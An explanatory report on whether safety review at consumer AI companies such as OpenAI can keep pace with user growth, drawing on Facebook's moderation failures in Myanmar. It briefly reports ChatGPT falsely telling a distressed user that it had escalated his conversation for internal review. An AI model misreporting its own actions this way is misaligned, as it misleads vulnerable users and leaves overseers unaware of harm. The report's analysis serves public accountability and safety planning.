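# Whether safety operations can keep pace with rapid growth at consumer AI companies

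## What safety operations do and why growth strains them

Safety operations are the staff, tools and procedures a company uses to detect, review, escalate and respond to harm on a live product. Social media companies usually call this work content moderation, or trust and safety. At a consumer AI company the product is a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and the harms range from fraud and child sexual exploitation to users planning an attack or talking about killing themselves. Training and testing before release prevent some of these harms, but a billion people will try things no tester thought of, and someone at the company has to notice when they do.

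### The path of a flagged conversation

Suppose a man spends an evening asking ChatGPT about the company that fired him. He begins with employment law, moves to the building's opening hours and security desk, and ends with questions about a rifle. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps such a conversation may go through.

The work starts with a flag, a mark on a conversation, post or account showing that it may need action. Most flags come from a classifier, a model that scores content for a given kind of harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. OpenAI runs classifiers alongside reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Flags can also come from user reports, though OpenAI's description of its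 process covers only automated detection.

The threshold a company sets determines how much work its reviewers have. In a hypothetical week, 1,000 conversations involve someone planning violence, and the classifier flags 4,000 conversations, 800 of them real cases. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 20%. If the company lowers the threshold, the classifier might flag 20,000 conversations and catch 950 of the real cases, so reviewers would read 16,000 more conversations to find 150 more dangerous ones. In practice, no company knows the true number of real cases, so it has to estimate prevalence, the share of all conversations that are harmful, by examining a random sample.

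Unreviewed flags form a backlog, and someone has to decide which to open first. A sensible ranking puts a possible shooting tomorrow ahead of a possible spam account. Ranking matters most when the backlog is long, because a dangerous case near the bottom may not be reviewed until it is too late. OpenAI has not said how it ranks its flags.

The next step is review, in which a person or a model examines a flagged item and decides whether to act. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They need this context because a classifier can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the person means. For example, the man who asked about a rifle may be writing a thriller. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation of the rules, or pass the case on.

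If the reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the same person from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and staff then review the decision. Appeals add to the work, but they also give the company some evidence of its mistakes. They can reveal wrongful bans but not violations that reviewers missed, because users who weren't banned have no reason to appeal.

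Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. OpenAI escalates only a limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess these cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the investigators conclude that someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. This kind of external escalation is called a referral. OpenAI deliberately keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never explicitly state the target, means and timing of an attack.

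OpenAI may contact some parents as well as the police. It may notify those who have linked their account to a teenager's when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In a separate post, OpenAI extended these notices to cases where it has deactivated the teenager's account over violent threats.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September, so that is about one referral for every six million users. The number is hard to interpret because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no baseline for it. Without knowing how many cases deserved a referral, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI selected cases carefully or missed a great many.

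Incidents do not fit this path because the problem lies in the product rather than in one user. An incident is an event in which the product, or a failure of its safeguards, harms or endangers many users or gravely harms a few. Reviewing conversations one at a time is too slow, so the company has to find the fault and stop it for everyone at once.

### How chatbots differ from social platforms

Most of this process would be familiar to a moderator at a social media company, but the material is different, which makes the work easier in some ways and harder in others.

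Some of the people who see a threat in a public post will report it, but a conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, observes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that only the user and the company can see an exchange, so outside researchers auditing a chatbot may have to ask users to donate their data. The same privacy leaves no neighbour, classmate or stranger to report a threat, and the man in the example is unlikely to report himself. Private messages on social platforms are also hidden from outsiders, but the recipient is a person who may be alarmed enough to report them. With a chatbot, detecting a threat depends almost entirely on the recall of the automated systems.

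Users still have complaints about things like false or defamatory answers. An essay in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology and democracy, argues that they should be able to object, get a reply and, where the harm is severe, reach a human. It also contrasts the published use policy for Meta's chatbot, which is just over three pages long, with the company's extensive rules for social media. Reviewers may have more detailed private guidance, but such a short public policy leaves users with little to cite when they think a decision was wrong.

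A chatbot company has one large advantage in return, because its product writes half of the text. It can train its model to refuse a request, to discuss violence without giving operational detail, or to steer someone in distress towards a local crisis line. Facebook can delete a post or show it to fewer people, but it cannot make the author write something else. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that ChatGPT would withhold practical information about weapons from users under 18. Rijo adds that the limit applies even when a teenager shows no sign of violent intent, and that ChatGPT can end a chat that has become fixated on violence.

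A change of this sort reaches every conversation without a reviewer having to read any of them. The company can also monitor the model as it writes. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists work on classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect and interrupt rule-breaking in real time. This control over the model is probably the best reason to think that chatbot companies could cope with growth better than social platforms did. But a refusal only stops the chatbot from helping. The man is still angry and at large, and only review and escalation deal with that. A bad change to the model's behaviour also reaches every conversation.

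A flagged chatbot conversation can also take much more work to review than a flagged post, because it is longer. A moderator can judge many posts in seconds. In a chatbot conversation, as OpenAI acknowledges, each message may look harmless while the pattern across a long exchange, or across several exchanges, suggests danger. A classifier that scores one message at a time would pass separate questions about employment law, opening hours and rifles, even if together they suggested danger. The company therefore needs software that follows the whole conversation, which takes more computing power, and reviewers who have time to read it.

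### How fast use has grown

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave both figures in a keynote that Willison (2025) covered in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, and OpenAI (2025) gives the same October total on its event page. Much of the increase came after March 2025. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* puts the count at 500 million at the end of that month and 700 million in August. By late February 2026 the count was 900 million, according to CTV News.

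OpenAI's later figures combine users of all its products. CTV News explains that the billion active users OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 included users of the programming tool Codex, although ChatGPT accounts for most of the total. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) also gives a combined figure, 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so that number is an upper limit for ChatGPT alone.

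Google's Gemini app has grown at a similar scale. It passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeated the figure with its October results. The total a year earlier was 650 million. In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) calculates the rise as about 54%. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks, so a billion monthly users is not equivalent to a billion weekly users.

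From 2023 to October 2025, ChatGPT's number of users doubled about every eight months. Over the following year it grew by 50% at most. In absolute numbers the pace hardly changed, at between 300 and 400 million more people a year, but a safety team that already serves 800 million people can absorb another 400 million more easily than a team that serves 100 million.

User counts may be a poor measure of use, which would make that less reassuring. In his keynote, Altman also gave figures for traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Willison recorded 200 million tokens a minute for 2023 and 6 billion for 2025, a token being a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Traffic therefore rose thirtyfold while weekly users rose eightfold. At Google, Rijo reports, the equivalent traffic more than quadrupled in the year in which the Gemini app gained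 its 54%. API traffic is not chatbot conversation, so these ratios cannot simply be carried over to ChatGPT or Gemini, but they suggest that a company that bases its safety planning on user counts could fall well short of what it needs.

### Why growth strains the work

A chatbot can serve a new user within seconds of sign-up, in any language the model has learned, if the company has enough computers. Safety operations expand more slowly because each step takes months. The company must recruit reviewers, vet them, train them on its rules and give them secure, restricted access to users' private conversations. For a new language, it needs fluent reviewers and real examples on which to test its classifiers. For a new country, it needs to know which police force to call, what the law allows it to disclose, and who will answer at night.

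A company is in hypergrowth when its users multiply within the time it takes to hire and train staff or build tools. Suppose a new reviewer takes six months from job advertisement to first decision, and the work grows in line with the number of users. If users double every eight months, a team hired to match today's work will face 68% more of it on the day it is ready. If users grow by 50% a year, it will face 22% more. The company can avoid the gap by hiring for forecast growth, but then it must pay for reviewers before it has the users, and the forecast will be too low if the product takes off unexpectedly.

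Load is the review work that arrives in a period, and capacity is the work the company can do in that period. Utilisation is load divided by capacity, and once it reaches 100% the backlog grows without limit. Review can fail locally even when average utilisation is healthy. Language coverage is the share of traffic in languages for which the company has tested classifiers and fluent reviewers, and it can fall even while the team grows, if the new users live where the company has not hired. The notorious case is Facebook in Myanmar, where few reviewers could read the posts that were inciting violence.

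Software could close much of the gap, since a company can add copies of a model that reviews flags about as fast as it adds copies of the chatbot. This would shorten the delay, and the main uncertainty would then be whether the model's decisions are right.

Outsiders have little information they can use to check any of this. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, requires all but small firms to publish reports at least yearly on the content they acted on, the complaints they received and the error rates of their automated tools. The largest firms must report twice a year and say how many reviewers they have for each EU language. OpenAI plans to publish its own Community Safety Report, in 2027 according to Constantin and early that year according to Rijo.

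Useful reports would have to cover speed and accuracy together, because a company can improve one by letting the other get worse. For example, reviewers could keep the backlog short by dismissing flags after a glance, or make few mistakes by reading everything twice while urgent cases wait. Speed is the time from flag to decision, above all for the most dangerous cases. Accuracy includes both the share of decisions that an expert upholds on review and the share of real cases that the process finds at all, measured in each language. Some of these measures may also serve as leading indicators, worsening before harm becomes visible. Together, they would help show whether review capacity holds steady as use multiplies.

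## How moderation fell behind growth at social platforms

Facebook's failure in Myanmar is the best-documented case of a platform outgrowing its moderation. Its users there rose from about 1 million in 2014 to 18 million in 2018, and in 2015 only a handful of people reviewed posts in Burmese. Journalists, UN investigators, a consultancy that Facebook hired and activists who had spent years warning the company have all written accounts of the failure. They agree on most of the facts about staffing, but it is harder to establish how much of the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, better moderation would have prevented.

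### A country comes online

In 2012, a year after decades of military rule ended, only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. The government then let two foreign companies into the mobile phone market, and the price of a SIM card soon fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the phone companies attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR, adds that most phones came with Facebook already installed and that shop owners often set up the customer's account. Many of the new users did not know how to use a browser or open an email account, and knew the internet only through Facebook.

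Facebook had not planned any of this. It had no office or staff in Myanmar, and the former head of one phone company told Reuters that the free data had been entirely his firm's idea. That partly excuses Facebook for being unprepared in 2013, but by 2016 it was promoting its own growth. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), an account by digital rights activists who had dealt with the company since 2012, describes two launches that spring: a scheme that let publishers earn money from articles on Facebook, and Free Basics, a package of free online services offered with the state phone company. Facebook did not consult the activists about the risks of Free Basics, and they doubt that it ever assessed those risks.

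The number of reviewers did not keep pace with the number of users. In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and there were about four by the end of that year. By June 2018 a team run by the consultancy Accenture in Kuala Lumpur had about 60. The user figures below come from a chart published with Reuters' investigation.

| | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer |
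|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.2 million | 1 | 1.2 million |
| 2015 | 7.3 million | about 4 | 1.8 million |
| Mid-2018 | 18 million | about 60 | 300,000 |

The company quadrupled its reviewers in 2015, but users multiplied by six, so each reviewer had more users to cover. The table has no row for 2016 or 2017, when users grew from 11 million to 15 million and the worst violence took place. Even in 2018, a Facebook official told Reuters it was "impossible to know" exactly how many Burmese speakers the company had on the job worldwide.

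Users per reviewer is only a rough guide to utilisation because it omits how much users report and how fast reviewers work. Former reviewers told Reuters that they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, although Facebook said it set no quota. That pace allows less than 30 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. At 1,000 items each, four people working with no days off could handle 4,000 items a day, and one report a day from every 1,800 users would have filled their time completely.

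Most of the people reviewing Burmese content spoke English until the first Burmese speakers arrived. One reviewer at Accenture's original site in Manila recalled that when the team could not understand a suspected case of hate speech, they told Facebook and left Facebook to solve the problem.

### The warnings

In 2012 riots between Buddhists and Rohingya in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, killed at least 80 people and drove about 140,000 from their homes. At a conference in Baku that November, Htaike Htaike Aung, who co-founded the Myanmar digital rights group MIDO, raised the spread of hate speech with Facebook policy executives. She raised it with them again in Bali in October 2013. She and her colleagues also emailed to ask how to get dangerous posts reviewed in an emergency, but according to the Myanmar Internet Project, nobody replied.

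The next warning went to a more senior executive. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying at Stanford, met Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, at the company's headquarters. Schrage put her in touch with Internet.org, the company's project for bringing the internet to poorer countries, and with a team that focused mainly on bullying at the time. Callan told Reuters that none of these people could deal with the actual problem.

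In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and riots broke out in the city of Mandalay in which two men died. The government briefly blocked Facebook and asked a consultant, Chris Tun, to contact the company. Tun eventually arranged for officials to report false news by email, but they had to translate the Burmese posts into English first.

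In March 2015, the researcher Matt Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters. When an employee asked him afterward whether he thought a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, he said yes. In a second talk there in May, David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, told executives that Facebook could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide, according to Wired. About a dozen employees attended in person and others watched by video. Madden left believing they would act.

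Facebook did translate its reporting tool by the end of 2014 and its rules in 2015, and it paid for campaigns that taught people how to behave online. The activists complain that Facebook treated the problem as one of naive users, when they had described organised groups with a political aim. BSR, whose assessment is generally sympathetic to Facebook, also advised the company not to become too defensive about its efforts, because local groups had been raising concerns since 2012. Facebook's director of policy for the region later told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond".

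### Reports without reviewers

Translating the reporting tool made it easier for users to report posts, but Facebook did not have enough reviewers to handle the reports. The Myanmar Internet Project found that only a small fraction of reports reached a reviewer. The system often closed the rest with a notice that the post did not break the rules, so users who had reported a threat wrongly believed that Facebook had reviewed it and found it acceptable.

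Many of them presumably stopped reporting. Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* quotes a Facebook spokesperson as saying that Myanmar had some of the world's lowest rates of user reporting for hate speech. Facebook blamed its reporting tools, technical trouble with fonts and users' unfamiliarity with the rules. These problems and the false notices probably all contributed. Facebook would therefore have received fewer reports as its handling of them got worse, making the moderation load look smaller than it was.

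Some reports also failed because reviewers never saw the caption. When users viewed a photo and chose to report the post, Facebook's system sent only the photo for review. In one case the photo showed an aid worker in Rakhine State and the caption called him a traitor to the nation. Activists complained for six weeks before a Facebook employee explained the problem, and by then people had shared the post more than 200 times. Facebook did not correct the misleading prompt until mid-2020. The activists estimate that the prompt spoiled hundreds of thousands of reports around the world.

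The activists also had a private channel to the company through emails, chat groups and Skype calls. By 2016 this volunteer-run channel was Facebook's main way of finding dangerous content in Myanmar. Most urgent cases came up in the evening, when the Facebook staff responsible for Myanmar were asleep in Australia. People in Myanmar usually shared posts by copying and pasting the text, but staff deleted only the copy that the activists had sent them. In June 2017 a Facebook manager advised the activists to use the ordinary reporting tool as well, saying that staff reviewed those reports within six hours on average. The activists later calculated a median closer to 48 hours, counting only the reports that staff reviewed.

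### The font problem

Better software might have made up for some of the missing reviewers, but Facebook had no Burmese classifiers in 2017. An attempt that year to find hate speech with lists of slurs also had problems, partly because of the way phones in Myanmar stored text.

Computers store each character as a number, and nearly all the world's devices follow Unicode, a standard that fixes the number for every character in every script. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a font with its own encoding, which assigned some of Unicode's Burmese numbers to different characters. The same string of numbers could be a sentence on one phone and gibberish on another. Zawgyi also let people type a vowel before or after its consonant with no visible difference. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* compares this to an English system in which CAT and CTA look identical on the screen.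 Software searching for a slur would have to check for every hidden spelling, and a classifier trained on text in one encoding would be unreliable on text in the other.

Facebook trained a model on text already known to be in Zawgyi or Unicode. The model estimates which encoding a new post uses, and the software converts everything to Unicode before the classifiers process it. The engineers built this with free tools from Google and put it into use in about the second half of 2018, a year after most of the Rohingya had fled.

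The fonts reasonably explain the poor software, but they do little to explain why there were so few reviewers, since a Burmese speaker with the right font can read Zawgyi. If anything, a company that knew its software could not process Burmese had more reason to hire people who could read it.

### Violence, publicity and hiring

On 25 August 2017, Rohingya militants attacked police posts in Rakhine State, Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. Rumours and threats flooded Facebook.

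Early in September, messages on Facebook Messenger warned both Buddhists and Muslims of violence on the 11th. Victoire Rio, who worked at Madden's technology hub, emailed Facebook on the 9th to warn that the messages could set off fighting across the country, and barely got a reply. In an interview the following spring, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organisations responded in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

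By then Facebook was under pressure from much more powerful people. In March 2018 the chair of a UN fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, Time reported. In April US senators questioned Zuckerberg, who promised dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. In August Reuters published its investigation, which had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims still on the site, some of which had been there for six years.

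Facebook expanded its moderation in Myanmar quickly in 2018. In August it conceded in a statement, *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018), that it had been too slow, and promised at least 100 reviewers by the end of the year. The same month it banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of the army. By early November it had 99 reviewers, according to *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), so each covered about 200,000 users. Facebook had added almost 40 reviewers in five months, compared with about three in all of 2015.

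Warofka also reports that Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar between July and September 2018. It had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. This is progress in detection, but the 63% is a share of the hate speech Facebook caught, so it doesn't measure how much it missed. A company that caught very little could still score 100% if its software found all of it before users reported it. An estimate of prevalence would have helped, but the UN mission regretted that Facebook could not provide one for individual countries.

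Adding reviewers did not immediately improve decisions. In Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, Rio describes a visible increase in moderation errors in the third quarter of 2018. She points out that many reviewers in Ireland came from the diaspora and had not lived in Myanmar since the country came online, so speaking the language was not always enough to understand a post. The problem persisted years later. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports that a year of monitoring found 232 Facebook posts serious enough to warrant restriction under international law.

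### What the leaked documents added

Facebook's headquarters may have overlooked Myanmar because it was a small market. Evidence on this came in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the US Congress a large cache of internal documents, usually called the Facebook Papers (e.g. Amnesty International, 2022).

Newspapers reported two figures from internal Facebook documents for the United States' share of the company's work on misinformation. The New York Times gave 87%, from a document that divided up the budget for time spent classifying misinformation. The Washington Post gave 84%, from a 2020 summary of what the company called "global remit/language coverage". The figures may well measure slightly different things, but North America had about a tenth of Facebook's daily users, so both imply that an American user got roughly 50 times as much of this effort as a user elsewhere.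 Facebook replied that the 87% left out the outside fact-checking organisations it pays, most of which are in other countries. The figures also cover only misinformation, in a period that included an American presidential election, and the imbalance for hate speech could have been smaller.

At the end of 2019, Facebook staff also sorted countries into tiers for protecting elections, according to Casey Newton in The Verge. Brazil, India and the United States were at the top and got "war rooms" that monitored the platform continuously. Five countries came next, then another 22 with less support. In all the others, Facebook would step in only if a moderator escalated something. Some ranking is unavoidable, since no company can run a war room for every country. But the bottom tier depended entirely on moderators noticing trouble, and in those countries Facebook was least likely to have moderators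 who could read the posts.

Even countries that Facebook considered high-risk could lack basic moderation tools. Facebook had put Ethiopia in its top tier for risk of conflict, according to CNN, but a 2020 internal review found that it had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. Civil war broke out there that November. The following March, staff warned that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities and that the company was not doing enough about it. The 2020 review also found no misinformation classifier for Burmese, two years after Facebook had promised to fix its problems in Myanmar.

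In Arabic, by contrast, Facebook removed too much. According to one document, its software for detecting terrorist content had a 77% error rate, which apparently means that about three-quarters of the Arabic posts it removed were harmless. Employees worried that the company was shutting people out of political debate. Arabic is one of the world's most widely spoken languages and Facebook employed many Arabic speakers, so a lack of staff cannot fully explain the failure. Arabic dialects differ so much that a moderator from Morocco may struggle with a post from Iraq, and a detection threshold low enough to catch all terrorist content will also flag many posts by journalists.

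Facebook responded to these stories by saying that it had native speakers reviewing content in more than 70 languages, could now detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, and had hired more people who knew the relevant countries. It admitted that it had more work to do on Arabic. The hiring was probably real, but the number of languages covered is a nearly worthless measure of capacity, because a language counts even if only one person reviews it, as was the case with Burmese in 2014.

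### The order of events

In Myanmar, Facebook gained millions of users while employing almost no one who knew the language. Outsiders warned the company for years, and people died. Facebook hired more staff after the story reached the UN and the US Senate. Ethiopia followed a fairly similar pattern, except that some of the clearest warnings came from Facebook's own employees. The company also says it had been adding staff there for two years before the documents came out, so publicity may have mattered less. The Arabic case was different because the main fault was bad software, and the harm fell on people whose posts were wrongly removed.

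These cases cannot show how often fast growth ends this way, because they are known for what went terribly wrong. There must be countries where Facebook grew just as fast with just as few reviewers and nothing much happened, but no one has written a report about them.

They give some idea of whether the company could have kept up, and in Myanmar I think it almost certainly could have.

Accenture's reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so 60 of them cost at most $720,000 a year in wages. Even if offices, managers and Accenture's fee multiplied that by five, the total would be under $4 million. Facebook made $15.9 billion in profit in 2017. Its hiring in the five months to November 2018 showed that recruitment was not an insurmountable obstacle either. A former US official gave Wired a more convincing explanation, that internet companies dislike spending money where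 they see no clear return.

Facebook had five years of warnings about Myanmar and enough money to act on them, but for most of that time it hardly tried. Myanmar is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that safety work cannot keep pace with hypergrowth. A company that did try might still fail, particularly if it had to do the same work in 50 languages at once, but this case can't show whether it would.

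### Would moderation have prevented the violence?

Facebook itself admits that its moderation capacity lagged behind its growth, which is about the strongest evidence one could expect. The claim that more capacity would have saved the Rohingya is much harder to support.

In its 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. But it said the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed a thorough and independent examination. The mission's longer report went further and called the link between hate speech and violence more than circumstantial. BSR thought the relationship was not fully understood, and warned that attention to Facebook could distract from the government and the army.

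The army's role is the main reason to doubt that removing hateful Facebook pages earlier would have stopped the 2017 operations against the Rohingya. The army began moving troops into northern Rakhine in early August, weeks before the militants attacked, and the UN mission concluded that the operations were foreseen and planned. Soldiers did most of the killing, and soldiers under orders do not need Facebook posts to prompt them. Propaganda could still have helped by making the public readier to accept the campaign. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) studied 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 to establish the military's part in spreading hatred of the Rohingya. Removing such pages earlier might have weakened public support for the operations.

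Moderation had a better chance of limiting mob violence. The Mandalay riots began with a rumour about a particular crime, and a Burmese speaker with the authority to remove it might have slowed its spread. Several outbreaks of violence in 2012 and 2013 also started with rumours on Facebook, according to the Myanmar Internet Project. It seems quite likely that a competent team working round the clock would have saved some lives in these cases, though nobody can say how many.

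Even that team would have needed different rules, because until 2018 Facebook's policy was to show false stories to fewer people rather than remove them. A reviewer who recognised a dangerous rumour would have had to leave it up. When activists reported posts to Facebook that urged Buddhists to take bamboo sticks and attack a Muslim conference, the company decided the posts were not incitement. Its ranking software also spread whatever provoked a reaction. The activists designed stickers for users to post in reply to hate speech, and later learned that the software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the hateful post to more people.

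Some of the propaganda would also have moved elsewhere. Reuters examined the new Twitter followers of one human rights campaigner and found that more than 1,200 of the accounts were created during five days at the height of the crackdown. Of the 564 that analysts checked, 62% were hostile to the Rohingya. But Twitter had far fewer users in Myanmar, so the campaign would have lost most of its local audience if it had been forced to move there.

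## How much review chatbots need and how much they get

ChatGPT has far more users than Facebook ever had in Myanmar, and OpenAI says "a small team" was reviewing its users' threats against other people in 2025. Whether that team is too small depends on how much there is to review. OpenAI does not publish that figure, but one can estimate it from the number of users, the share who may be in danger and the time a review takes.

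### The people who read flagged chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) mentions "a small team" of reviewers but gives no headcount. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

A team can fall behind on thousands of trivial flags with little harm if it still opens urgent cases within minutes. The words "too late to help" in the title suggest that urgent cases are waiting too.

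"Small" and "tiny" are vague, but Facebook's staffing in Myanmar offers a rough yardstick. In mid-2018 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for every 300,000 users there. OpenAI would need 4,000 reviewers to match that ratio across its 1.2 billion weekly users, and a team that size would not be called tiny. Even a team of 1,000 would leave each reviewer with 1.2 million users, the same ratio as in 2014, when a single contractor in Dublin covered all of Myanmar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because its model can refuse dangerous requests and a chat does not spread to thousands of readers as a post does. OpenAI may well need fewer reviewers per user than a social network in a country on the edge of mass violence.

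OpenAI does pay many people to read chats, but to improve its models, so they should not count as safety reviewers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to show this practice and that the prompts these people read can contain sensitive personal information. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. The project weakens two possible excuses for a small safety team, that suitable readers are too hard to find and that privacy forbids letting so many people see private chats. Safety review is still harder to staff, because it has to continue over weekends, while work on improving a model can wait.

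### The harms OpenAI was not looking for

Reviewers only see what the company has decided to search for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They found that in early 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

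Without a search, nothing was flagged, so one of the first warnings came by email. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began hearing from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails on to several colleagues to investigate. That month Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and he took his life in April. The reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, but this count covers only the cases that journalists could trace.

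OpenAI could probably have detected some of this earlier. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe in May 2025 that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that transcript. If so, the technical means of noticing such a conversation were available, but OpenAI lacked a decision to look and someone to act on the result.

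Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. Facebook's users in Myanmar got a similar false assurance when the system closed their reports unread. A user who believes the company already knows about a problem has little reason to report it again.

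Gretchen Krueger, who was a policy researcher at OpenAI in 2020, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." That year, two years before ChatGPT existed, she tested how the company's language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of its answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance.

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study could not easily separate cause from effect, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. The direction hardly matters for planning, because if heavy users are the ones who need help, the review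 workload can grow when people talk to ChatGPT for longer, even in a month when it gains no new users.

By November 2025 OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could get an alert if their child showed signs of planning it. Detection is of little use if the alert never goes out. Nearly a year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts had not been sent.

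### Two public counts

OpenAI regularly publishes how many reports of child exploitation it makes and how many requests for user data it receives from governments. Both counts have risen, but only one has grown faster than the number of users.

American companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. OpenAI made 75,027 of these reports in the first half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

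| | Earlier half-year | First half of 2026 | Change | Change in weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-exploitation reports | 75,027 (first half of 2025) | 126,597 | +69% | about +80% |
| Non-content data requests | 224 (second half of 2025) | 620 | +177% | about +13% |
| Content data requests | 75 (second half of 2025) | 146 | +95% | about +13% |
| Emergency data requests | 10 (second half of 2025) | 28 | +180% | about +13% |

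The last column compares the user count nearest the middle of each period: 500 million at the end of March 2025, 800 million in October 2025, and 900 million in late February 2026, from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

Child-exploitation reports therefore grew a little more slowly than users, from about 150 per million weekly users to about 141. A load that rises in step with users is easy to forecast, but the number of reports also depends on what the company detects. In a document from October 2025, OpenAI describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, a classifier from the child-protection group Thorn, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Each time the company improves one of these tools or applies it to a new kind of file, the count goes up even if users' behavior hasn't changed. A falling rate per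 user, meanwhile, could mean that offenders have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced another detection tool in November 2026. If the company uses it on its own products, the next count will be even harder to compare with the last.

The number of reports also differs from the number of offenders. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or the same image, for example when the image turns up in different accounts. It also sends supplementary reports in the worst cases.

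Data requests, by contrast, measure how interested police and other agencies are in what people have told ChatGPT. Non-content requests, usually subpoenas, cover details such as names, email addresses and payment records, while content requests, such as search warrants, cover the conversations themselves. Non-content requests nearly tripled in six months, while the number of users rose by about an eighth. This is probably because detectives have learned that chat histories make useful evidence, since crime involving ChatGPT is unlikely to have tripled in that time.

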